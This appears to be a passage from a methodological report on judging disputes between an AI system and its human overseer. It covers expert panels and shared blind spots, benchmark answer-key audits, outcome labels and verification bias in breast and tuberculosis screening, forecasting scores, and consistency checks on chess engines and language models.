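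or 93 cases. The median study in the review by Bertens and colleagues had a panel judge 153 patients, so this is a realistic number.

Ninety-three disputes is also a minimum, because in about half of all samples that size, the AI's share will fall below 60% by chance and the interval will include 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital needs about 194 disputes. That is more than it has, and at a disagreement rate of 15%, it would have to collect about 1,300 cases to find that many.

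The required sample size depends mostly on how far q is from one half. If the AI were right in 55% of disputes, the formula would give 381 cases instead of 93. In World 1, the AI is right in only a third of disputes over scans from the portable machine, so the formula gives 31 for those scans. Each type of scan needs its own sample, but the sample can be small when one party is much better on that type.

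### When the panel makes mistakes

Let a be the chance that the panel is right when the AI is right, and b the chance that it is right when the overseer is right. The panel sides with the AI when it correctly recognises an AI win or wrongly rejects an overseer win, so its share of verdicts for the AI is

q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

| Panel, with q = 0.6 | a | b | Verdicts for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
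| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Errs equally in both directions | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Shares the overseer's blind spots | 55% | 90% | 37% |

If the AI is right in 60% of disputes, a panel that is right 80% of the time, whichever side is correct, will side with the AI in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of them. Errors of this kind move the share towards 50%, but not past it, as long as the panel does better than chance. The hospital can compensate with a larger sample. It needs 263 cases to tell 56% from 50%, compared with 93 to tell 60% from 50%.

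A larger sample does not correct for blind spots that the panel shares with the overseer. Suppose the AI wins 60% of disputes, but the panel members learned from the same textbooks as the overseer and tend to overlook the same early signs of pneumonia. They recognise 90% of the overseer's wins but only 55% of the AI's. They are right in 69% of disputes, yet they side with the AI in only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 37%. With 93 cases, the confidence interval runs from 27% to 47%, so the hospital would confidently but wrongly conclude that the overseer is the better judge. More cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. With b at 90%, the estimate favours the overseer whenever the panel recognises fewer than about 77% of the AI's wins.

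Adding more of the same experts doesn't help either. Suppose each of three experts has these rates, and their errors are otherwise independent. The majority is right in 97% of the disputes where the overseer is right, but in only 57% of those where the AI is right. The majority sides with the AI in 36% of all disputes, slightly less often than a single expert does. An expert from another field who doesn't share the blind spot would help more than two extra radiologists. If the hospital knew a and b, it could correct for them when training the rule, but it can't learn them from the panel's verdicts.

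Krippendorff's alpha can measure how much panel members agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues used it with experts who classified the sources that AI models cited in answers about politics. On about 150 sources, experts who had not helped write the guidelines reached 0.83 when sorting sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and 0.69 when judging whether a state controlled the outlet. Agreement on state control had been 0.93 during the earlier calibration phase, so agreement reached in calibration may not carry over fully to a new group.

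Clearer instructions can raise agreement. When Wilde and colleagues rewrote their guidelines, alpha for the type of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82. But alpha measures how reproducible the verdicts are, not whether they are correct. Telling every radiologist to ignore faint opacities would also raise agreement, but it would make the panel worse at recognising cases where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Agreement is likely to be lower on disputed scans than on ordinary ones, so a hospital should measure it on the disputed scans.

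### Estimating agreement when one expert saw each case

Panels are expensive, and many organisations already have thousands of past decisions, each made by a single expert. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate from such records which cases experts would have agreed on. They used data from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports should be investigated. The county uses a model that predicts whether the child will be removed from the home. Many children at risk need help but not removal, so removal captures only part of what the call workers look for.

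De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a separate model to predict the call workers' decisions. Suppose this model predicts a 95% chance of investigation for certain calls, and workers did send about 95% of them for investigation. This would mean that workers treat those calls almost alike if calls reached workers at random, but the calls a worker gets depend on the shift. One night worker may have handled nearly all of those calls, in which case the 95% may reflect that worker's habit.

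To find out, the researchers estimate how much the prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more in training. They could retrain the model once for every worker, but an influence function gives an approximate answer from the model they already have. For worker h and case x, the influence is

−(1/n_h) · ∇P(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · G_h

Here n_h is the number of cases that h decided, and G_h is the sum of the training loss gradients over those cases, which measures their pull on the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The gradient ∇P(x) converts that change into a change in the prediction for x. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

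A case enters the "consistent" set if the model is nearly certain of the decision, the worker did make that decision, and the prediction does not depend on only a few workers. The last condition is met if every worker's influence on the prediction is negligible, or if the influence is spread over enough workers and mostly favors the predicted decision (more than 80% of it in the hotline data). The method does not establish whether workers agree on the remaining cases, because a model may fail to predict a decision either when workers disagree or when it lacks information they had, such as what the caller said.

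De-Arteaga and colleagues propose three uses for the consistent set:

- In label amalgamation, they train one model, using the experts' decisions as labels on consistent cases and the recorded outcomes everywhere else.
- The hybrid model combines a model of expert decisions with a model of outcomes, and uses the first on consistent cases and the second on the others.
- The deferral model makes no recommendation on consistent cases, which go to the human, and specialises in the rest.

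This deferral model defers the cases on which experts agree. It doesn't compare their accuracy with the AI's, so using it amounts to assuming that q is below one half wherever experts are consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues report results only for the hybrid because they expect it and the deferral model to perform almost identically if the same experts take the deferred cases.

They tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. They had defined which patients needed priority, so they knew the correct answers. They measured the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A model trained on hospital admissions scored 0.80. Label amalgamation raised this to 0.86, even in a scenario where a model that imitated the experts scored 0.43. The hybrid, which chooses between two models case by case,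 stayed at about 0.80, so in these tests the gain came from changing the training labels.

On 46,544 real hotline calls from 2010 to 2014, amalgamation again did better than the hybrid. The quarter of calls it rated riskiest included more that led to services for the family, or to a social worker's finding that the report was justified, than the quarter rated riskiest by the model trained on removals. It predicted removals about as well as that model did. Services and justified findings are useful checks because neither model was trained on them. But both outcomes depend partly on social workers' judgment, and they exist only for calls that somebody chose to investigate. If every call worker wrongly dismissed a certain kind of call, the records would contain no outcome to reveal the mistake.

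In the simulations, the method failed when the experts' bias was uniform, because it treated that bias as expertise. When all 20 experts turned away every woman, including those who needed priority, amalgamation scored 0.60 and the hybrid 0.54, far below the 0.80 of the model that ignored the experts. Amalgamation still scored above 0.80 when only half of the experts did this, or when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. The influence check also worked as intended when a single biased expert had seen nearly all the women.

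De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis of the decisions alone can separate shared knowledge from shared error. They suggest checking for a warning sign, which is a change in how often the model selects members of a particular group after amalgamation. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where it worked. In the hotline data, the share of top-rated calls that involved a Black child rose only from 48.8% to 50.0%. This check works only if someone already suspects which group to look at. If radiologists all overlook a sign that the AI detects, the affected patients may have nothing else in common, and the deferral model would send them all to the radiologists.

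### Audits that overturned the answer key

Experts also vet the answer keys of benchmarks, the sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI models. An answer that differs from the key counts as the model's error. In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI re-examined three well-known benchmarks and found that the key or the question was often flawed instead.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three engineers had independently reviewed each one. A solution counts as correct if it passes a set of software tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the benchmark again because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models'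 limitations. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a working solution failed if it used a different one. Anyone can confirm this by reading the description and the tests, regardless of how many experts had approved the problem. Recorded reasons are valuable to a panel because they allow the same kind of check.

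The 59.4% is not an estimate of q, because a flawed test can reject correct solutions even if o3's own solution was also wrong. The sample was also not random, since OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with. The flaws it found affect about 16% of the full benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 problems it did not audit.

OpenAI also became suspicious of correct answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. Because the model's agreement with the answer key came from its training data, that agreement was not evidence that the task was fair. An AI may likewise agree with a panel because it was trained on cases that the panel's members had labelled earlier.

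*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark the company had previously recommended. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

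The two reviews differed most over tests lenient enough to pass incomplete solutions. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the other review. Searching only models' failures would miss these faults, because the key marks the model's incomplete solution as correct. Such faults inflate benchmark scores but matter less for a deferral rule, where shared errors cancel.

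FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians, needed even more repairs. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. Epoch's notices give no reason for the review, so it is unclear whether models' answers prompted it, as they did at OpenAI. Epoch wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, which suggests that the old key had marked some correct answers as wrong.

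The auditors' method carries over to radiology, though their error rates do not. They re-examined cases where a capable model disagreed with the experts' key and looked for a fault that others could verify. A programmer can rerun the tests and a mathematician can redo a calculation, but radiologists who disagree about a faint opacity can only look at the same scan again, unless what later happens to the patient shows who was right.

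## Waiting for outcomes that show who was right

Sometimes a hospital can settle a dispute by waiting. If the AI reads a mammogram as cancer and the radiologist reads it as clear, a tumour may appear within a year or two. Waiting also shows whether a forecast event happens or a repaired machine breaks down again. Whether a tumour appears doesn't depend on anyone's training or opinions, so the outcome can reveal a mistake that a whole panel of experts would have made.

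### When an outcome can serve as a label

An outcome has to meet four conditions before a deferral rule can safely learn from it:

- People observe the outcome whichever party prevailed. Suppose an AI blames a machine's vibration on a worn bearing and the technician blames a loose belt. The technician tightens the belt, and a week later the vibration returns. The technician was wrong, but nobody has tested the AI's answer.
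- The decision did not change the outcome. Precautionary antibiotics can break this condition by curing a pneumonia that nobody has confirmed.
- The outcome measures what the decision was about. Removals from the home fell short of this at the Allegheny County hotline.
- The outcome arrives before the AI or the overseer has changed. If a label takes three years to arrive, it applies to the software and staff of three years ago.

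Breast screening can fail all four.

### Cancers that nobody looked for

A radiologist who sees something suspicious on a mammogram recalls the woman for further examination, and a biopsy can then settle whether she has cancer. If only the AI flags the scan, and its flag does not trigger a recall, she has no biopsy and the disagreement is not resolved. This leads to verification bias, an error in the accuracy figures that arises because the radiologist's readings determine who gets the definitive test.

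*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a study of clinics in Yichang, China, found that only 1.7% of the software's positive readings matched a diagnosis. The researchers call this figure "almost certainly an underestimate" because nobody followed up the flagged patients whom doctors had not diagnosed. Some of those patients may have had tuberculosis.

Some breast cancers that screening misses are found later as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. They make up about 30% of cancers among women who attend screening, according to Onkologi i Sverige's *AI + magnetkamera ökar tidig upptäckt av bröstcancer*.

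An interval cancer after an AI-only flag suggests that the AI was right, but the tumour may not have been visible on the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82.

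The AI may also have flagged the wrong spot. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers. The AI had marked the site of the later tumour in 16 of them and a different place in 11. A hospital that recorded only "the AI flagged the scan and cancer followed" would count the AI as right in all 27. It could also count a correct flag as a false alarm, because a slow tumour may not cause symptoms until long after the follow-up ends.

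### How missing tests distort q(x)

In World 1, the AI was right in 90 of the hospital's 150 disputes, so q averaged 60%. Suppose those disputes divide as follows:

| Who reported disease | Disputes | Patients who were ill | Disputes the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the overseer | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The hospital acts on the overseer's readings, so it orders a definitive test only for the 50 patients in the second row. If it leaves the other 100 out of its calculation, the AI appears to be right in 35 of 50 disputes, or 70%. If it counts untested patients as healthy, the AI appears to be right in 35 of 150, or 23%. Waiting until a fifth of the 55 missed illnesses come to light would raise the second figure only to 46 of 150, or 31%.

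So the same missing tests can make the AI look better or worse than it is, depending on how the hospital handles untested patients. Counting them as healthy is especially harmful to a deferral rule. An illness that only the AI detects is then always counted as an AI error, so the rule learns to dismiss all such findings. Leaving the patients out gives the rule no examples of these findings to learn from.

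### Testing a random share of the disputes

The hospital can fix this without testing everyone. It randomly picks 20 of the 100 patients whom only the AI reported as ill and tests them. On average, 11 of the 20 will be ill. Each tested patient represents five, so the hospital estimates that 55 of the 100 were ill. Adding the 35 disputes from the other row gives 90 out of 150, which is the correct 60%.

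In general, let π_i be the chance that the hospital tests case i, and let N be the number of disputes. The estimate is a sum over the tested cases:

estimated q = (1/N) · Σ I(AI right in case i) / π_i

Here π_i is 1 for the overseer's positives and 0.2 for the AI's. The hospital could instead test half of the scans with a high AI score and a tenth of the rest, which would give those cases weights of 2 and 10. The hospital needs to know each scan's chance of being tested, and none of these chances can be zero. If doctors swap patients in and out of the lottery, the weights no longer match the real chances and the bias returns.

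One drawback is statistical uncertainty. With 11 ill patients out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that row runs from 33% to 77%. Distinguishing 55% from 50% still takes 381 cases, and here each case is a patient who undergoes a test that the radiologist considered unnecessary. However, the hospital doesn't need to test patients whose scans both parties called clear, because agreed cases cancel out in the comparison, and this spares most women in a screening programme.

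The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI did something close to this. Its software, AISmartDensity, estimates the risk that a mammogram has missed a cancer. At Karolinska University Hospital, it rated 4,555 of 59,810 women with clear mammograms as high-risk, according to UA.News' *Sweden*. The researchers enrolled 1,315 of them and offered a random group an MRI scan, while the others continued with ordinary screening.

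Onkologi i Sverige reported the trial's first results in 2024. MRI scans had found 36 cancers among 559 women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared. If a high-risk rating counts as a claim that the woman has cancer, the AI was right in about 6% of these disputes, and a rule that counted errors equally would always side with the radiologists. But following the AI is still better if missing a cancer is more than about 14.5 times as bad as an unnecessary MRI, because there were 523 clear scans and 36 cancers.

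Later results show that waiting alone would have missed many of the cancers MRI found. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on 27 months of follow-up, which counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 among high-risk women without MRI, well under half of the 64 per 1,000 that MRI had found in women selected the same way. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the follow-up count excludes small tumours found at the next routine screen.

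Among women in the MRI group, the rate was only 4.8 per 1,000, not far above the just under 3 that UA.News gives for low-risk women. The AI's warnings would look almost baseless in this group if judged by late cancers alone, even though MRI had confirmed them. The scans had found the tumours early, so fewer were left to surface later. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports a similar effect in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial, where MRI reduced interval cancers by more than 80%. A hospital that tests a random share of disputes should therefore use the test result as the label rather than wait to see who falls ill.

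### CoDoC: a deferral rule trained on outcomes

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues trained a deferral rule on medical outcomes in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). Their system, CoDoC, works with an existing AI that nobody can modify. Each training example consists of the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the patient's true condition. Once trained, the rule takes only the score as input.

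The rule depends on how much the hospital values finding cancers compared with avoiding false alarms. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. At a score z where the AI reports cancer, deferring changes the result only if the clinician would say "clear". Write f(z, clear | cancer) for how common that combination of score and reading is among women with cancer, and f(z, clear | no cancer) for how common it is among the others. Deferring is the better option when

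(1 − λ) · f(z, clear | no cancer) > λ · f(z, clear | cancer)

Suppose, in one band of scores where the AI reports cancer, clinicians clear 1% of all women with cancer and 3% of all women without it. Deferring on that band lowers sensitivity by 1 point and raises specificity by 3 points. If λ is 0.5, the rule defers. If λ is 0.8, the loss of 0.8 × 1 exceeds the gain of 0.2 × 3, so the rule keeps the AI's answer. Where the AI reports no cancer, the same comparison applies to women whom clinicians would recall.

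When the training data contain few cancers, many cut-offs fit equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the estimated distributions before comparing them, which leaves one clear boundary. Smoothing worked better than searching for cut-offs directly when the dataset was small and American, but the two methods gave nearly identical results on larger datasets.

The main test used scans of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. They found 414 such women. The standard English procedure uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred to that procedure, specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the procedure alone, and sensitivity was about the same (68.3% with CoDoC and 67.6% without). The number of human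 readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. In a version that deferred to a single reader, the rule had no information about age but deferred more often on women over 70, for whom the AI gave more false alarms than the reader.

Follow-up was much shorter in a dataset from NYU Langone Health in New York, where only a positive biopsy within 120 days counted as cancer. Of its 14,148 examinations, 13,780 came from patients who had no biopsy. A tumour that only the AI noticed would usually count as a false alarm. The radiologists' sensitivity was 96.7% there, compared with 62.7% for the first reader in England. Some of that gap is real, because the American radiologists recalled more women, and some of the English tumours probably developed after the scan. But the short window must also have hidden some of the American radiologists' misses.

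The tuberculosis data are much stronger. All 23,954 people in the analysis, from three screening centres in Dhaka, had both a chest X-ray and Xpert, a genetic test for the bacteria, so the test result was available whoever was right about the X-ray. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone for three of five commercial AI systems, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It did not improve on the two strongest systems. Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better rule could have done so by letting the rule train on the test set and defer in up to ten separate score ranges, but even this gained almost nothing.

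Xpert isn't a perfect label either. Dvijotham and colleagues note that a full sputum culture would be the gold standard, and that a radiologist may notice other lung diseases that a tuberculosis test doesn't detect. They also used only past records, so nobody acted on the rule's choices. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore describes CoDoC's use as "a hypothetical medical setting".

### What a large screening trial can settle

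The Swedish MASAI trial compared entire screening procedures. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). In the AI group, software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and showed the radiologists its findings.

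Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts after two years:

| Group | Women | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 53,043 | 338 | 82 | 81% |
| Standard double reading | 52,872 | 262 | 93 | 74% |

The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the difference in interval cancers as not significant. Since the groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size, the standard group probably had a similar number of tumours, many of them still undiscovered after two years. If it had 420, like the AI-supported group, its radiologists found 62% of them rather than 74%. Chance may explain part of the difference in totals, and some of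 the extra tumours might never have caused harm. However, the same paper calls the benefit genuine because most of them were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI is good evidence that this way of using AI works, but it doesn't provide q(x). The radiologists saw the AI's findings before they decided, so for most scans there is no independent human answer to compare with the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set AI score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. But the people who then decided whether to recall the woman may tend to miss the same things as the first readers, and women they didn't recall remained untested.

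By the time results arrive, the software has often changed. MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara, enrolled its participants in 2021 and 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gives its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, but both versions give it to about 45% of interval cancers. So a q(x) estimated for the old version may be wrong for some kinds of tumour and still right for others. A hospital can run the new version on stored scans, but the old records contain no biopsies of women whom only the new version would have flagged.

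### Early substitutes for late outcomes

Researchers shorten the wait with a surrogate outcome, an early result that stands in for a later one. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that breast cancer deaths take a long time to evaluate, so researchers use the interval cancer rate as a surrogate.

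A hospital could do something similar for individual disputes. Suppose it repeats the scan after six months for every woman whom only the AI flagged. In its older records, cancer followed within three years in 40% of women whose second scan showed a change and in 2% of the others. If 20% of the new group show a change, the hospital can estimate, without waiting three years, that the AI was right in 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 9.6% of these disputes.

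This assumes that the second scan captures everything relevant to the later outcome. With S for the surrogate and Y for the late outcome,

P(Y | S, x, who prevailed) = P(Y | S)

and this probability must be the same in the old records and the new cases. Suppose a new version of the AI has learned to spot slow tumours that hardly change in six months. The true cancer rate among women with an unchanged second scan might then be 10% instead of 2%, and the AI would be right in 16% of disputes rather than 9.6%. The surrogate would hide the very improvement that the hospital wanted to measure. The only way to find out is to keep following some of the women for the full three years.

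### Forecasts that resolve

Forecasting avoids most of these problems. The public learns whether a bill passed by March regardless of whose forecast was right, and most forecasts don't influence the result. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An AI might give a bill a 70% chance of passing while its overseer gives it 40%. If the bill passes, the AI scores 0.09 and the overseer scores 0.36. If it fails, the AI scores 0.49 and the overseer scores 0.16.

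A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecast better. Suppose the bill's true chance was 60%, and the AI's forecast was closer to it. The overseer would still score better 40% of the time. The AI's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.27 − 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.03, which is small compared with how much the advantage varies from one question to the next. If every dispute were like this one, it would take about 369 independent questions to show that the AI was better, compared with 93 disputes for an error-free panel in World 1. The natural training target for a deferral rule is the AI's Brier score minus the overseer's on each question, which the rule then compares with the burden of asking.

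Researchers already train forecasting models on resolved questions, but the work described here does not yet train deferral rules this way. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a language model makes four forecasts of each event. After the event resolves, each forecast is scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, and training makes the model more likely to produce forecasts like those that beat the average of the four. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) applies a Brier-score reward to more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and lets the model search only for information published before each question's cutoff. Training improved the model's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, by 30–40%. The trained model also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive system, but the gap (0.254 to 0.256 on 265 questions)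 is small enough to be chance.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that the answers to old questions may already be in a model's training data, in which case the model is recalling them rather than forecasting. An AI that recalls the answers would seem to win disputes that it would lose on new questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids this by testing only on markets that opened on or after 31 August 2026, six days after training ended. A team that trains a deferral rule should likewise record both parties' forecasts before the answer exists.

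Short-dated questions are plentiful. *AlphaBet* (2026) generated 52,183 training questions from news articles for a comparison model, all with resolution dates within a seven-month period. Questions about the 2040s won't resolve in time to be used for training, so a deferral rule for them has to be trained on short-dated questions instead. That may favour the AI unfairly, because reading the morning's news faster than the overseer helps it predict next week's vote but hardly helps it predict events two decades away.

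Outcomes are also harder to use as labels when forecasts guide decisions. A prediction of what unemployment will be if the central bank raises interest rates can be scored only if the bank raises them. A flood warning may lead a town to build a barrier that keeps the water out, which can make a sound warning look wrong. When no outcome will arrive in time, the overseer can still check whether either party's own forecasts contradict each other.

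## Using consistency checks to find errors

A consistency check tests whether answers to related questions obey a rule that the true answers must obey. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so we can tell before the election that at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

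### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be several inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which nobody knows. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation between answers. A check is valid if

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

A model f passes the check if its own answers, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), also satisfy Q. In the election example, P is "the second event can happen only if the first does", and Q is "the second probability is no higher than the first". If P holds but the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

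The check doesn't show which forecast is wrong. The forecaster could raise the 40%, lower the 50%, or compromise by moving both to 45%. Yuan and colleagues point out that the compromise improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% for the first event and 40% for the second. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the compromise makes it wrong.

Even so, such rules can supply information that counts of agreement lack. Reversing the correct answer to every dispute turned World 1 into World 2 without changing the records, but when questions are related, the reversed answers may contradict each other. Suppose the AI answers "yes" when asked whether a bill will pass by March and "no" when asked whether it will pass by June, and the overseer gives the opposite answers. A bill that passes by March has also passed by June, so the AI can't be right in both disputes,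 and the overseer must be right in at least one.

### Contradictions in a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test an AI that is better than any human judge, so they chose Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Even a grandmaster can't supply the correct rating for most positions, but an amateur can verify that two positions must have the same one. The researchers used four such relations:

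- Without pawns or castling, the orientation of the board doesn't matter, so rotating or mirroring it should not change the rating.
- Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White should not change the rating for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change that player's prospects.
- Making the move that Leela itself recommends should not change them much either.

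| Check | Positions tested | Rating shifts by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions occurred in only 0.6% of the 200,000 boards, but that is about 1,200 boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move allowed White a decisive attack on the king.

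Leela's consistency improved slowly as it searched further ahead. Eight times as much search reduced failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a shift counted as a failure.

How hard testers search also affects which contradictions they find. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards with the largest contradictions, swaps pieces between them, makes small changes and repeats. It found shifts of more than 0.75 on 0.09% of boards, nine times the rate of random sampling. Its advantage was limited to severe failures, as it found mild shifts on only 8.9% of boards, compared with 15.0% for random sampling. If a hospital searched for the AI's contradictions this way but asked the radiologist only randomly chosen questions, the AI would look worse than it is.

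Players of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, one that rated positions with a neural network and an older one that used hand-written rules. They adjusted both to play about as well as Leela. Playing the recommended move changed the engine's rating by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions for the neural version and 1.6% for the older one. The older version needed far more search to play at that level, and when they cut its search to match the neural version's, its failure rate rose to 4.4%.

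### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Language models in 2023 failed simple consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points on 10.9% of questions, and on 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the defendant's criminal record worse. A smaller model, trained to detect human-rights violations in court cases, changed half of its "no violation" predictions when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily.

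Newer models do better on simple checks, at least in some settings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models gave sensible probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different teams winning the same title, and to nested ones, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. Most models scored very well. The outcomes in that test belonged to a single forecasting event, which may make it easier for a model to keep its probabilities consistent. Yuan and colleagues put each question separately to GPT-5.1, which searched the web before answering. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square).

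Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a harder rule, which applies when the answer depends on a fact that the model has to infer. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Given their track records, the chance that one of them, the Gazette, is a careful source is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

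0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models passed the simple checks almost every time, so a hospital that used only such checks on a current AI might find very few contradictions even if the AI was often wrong.

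### Estimating accuracy from broken rules

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses contradictions between classifiers to estimate how often each one errs. Its main data come from Never Ending Language Learning, a project in which software sorts noun phrases into categories. Every cat is an animal, and nothing can be both a city and an animal. So if one classifier labels 40 phrases as cities and another labels the same 40 as animals, they have made at least 40 errors between them.

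To get from such minimums to estimates, the method treats two sets of numbers as unknown: the true category of each phrase and the error rate of each classifier. All of them lie between 0 and 1, and logical rules connect them. One rule is that if a phrase is truly an animal and a classifier calls it a city, that classifier is in error. Suppose the classifier is 0.9 sure that a phrase is a city, and the current estimate that it is an animal is 0.8. The penalty for breaking the rule is then

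0.9 + 0.8 − 1 − e = 0.7 − e

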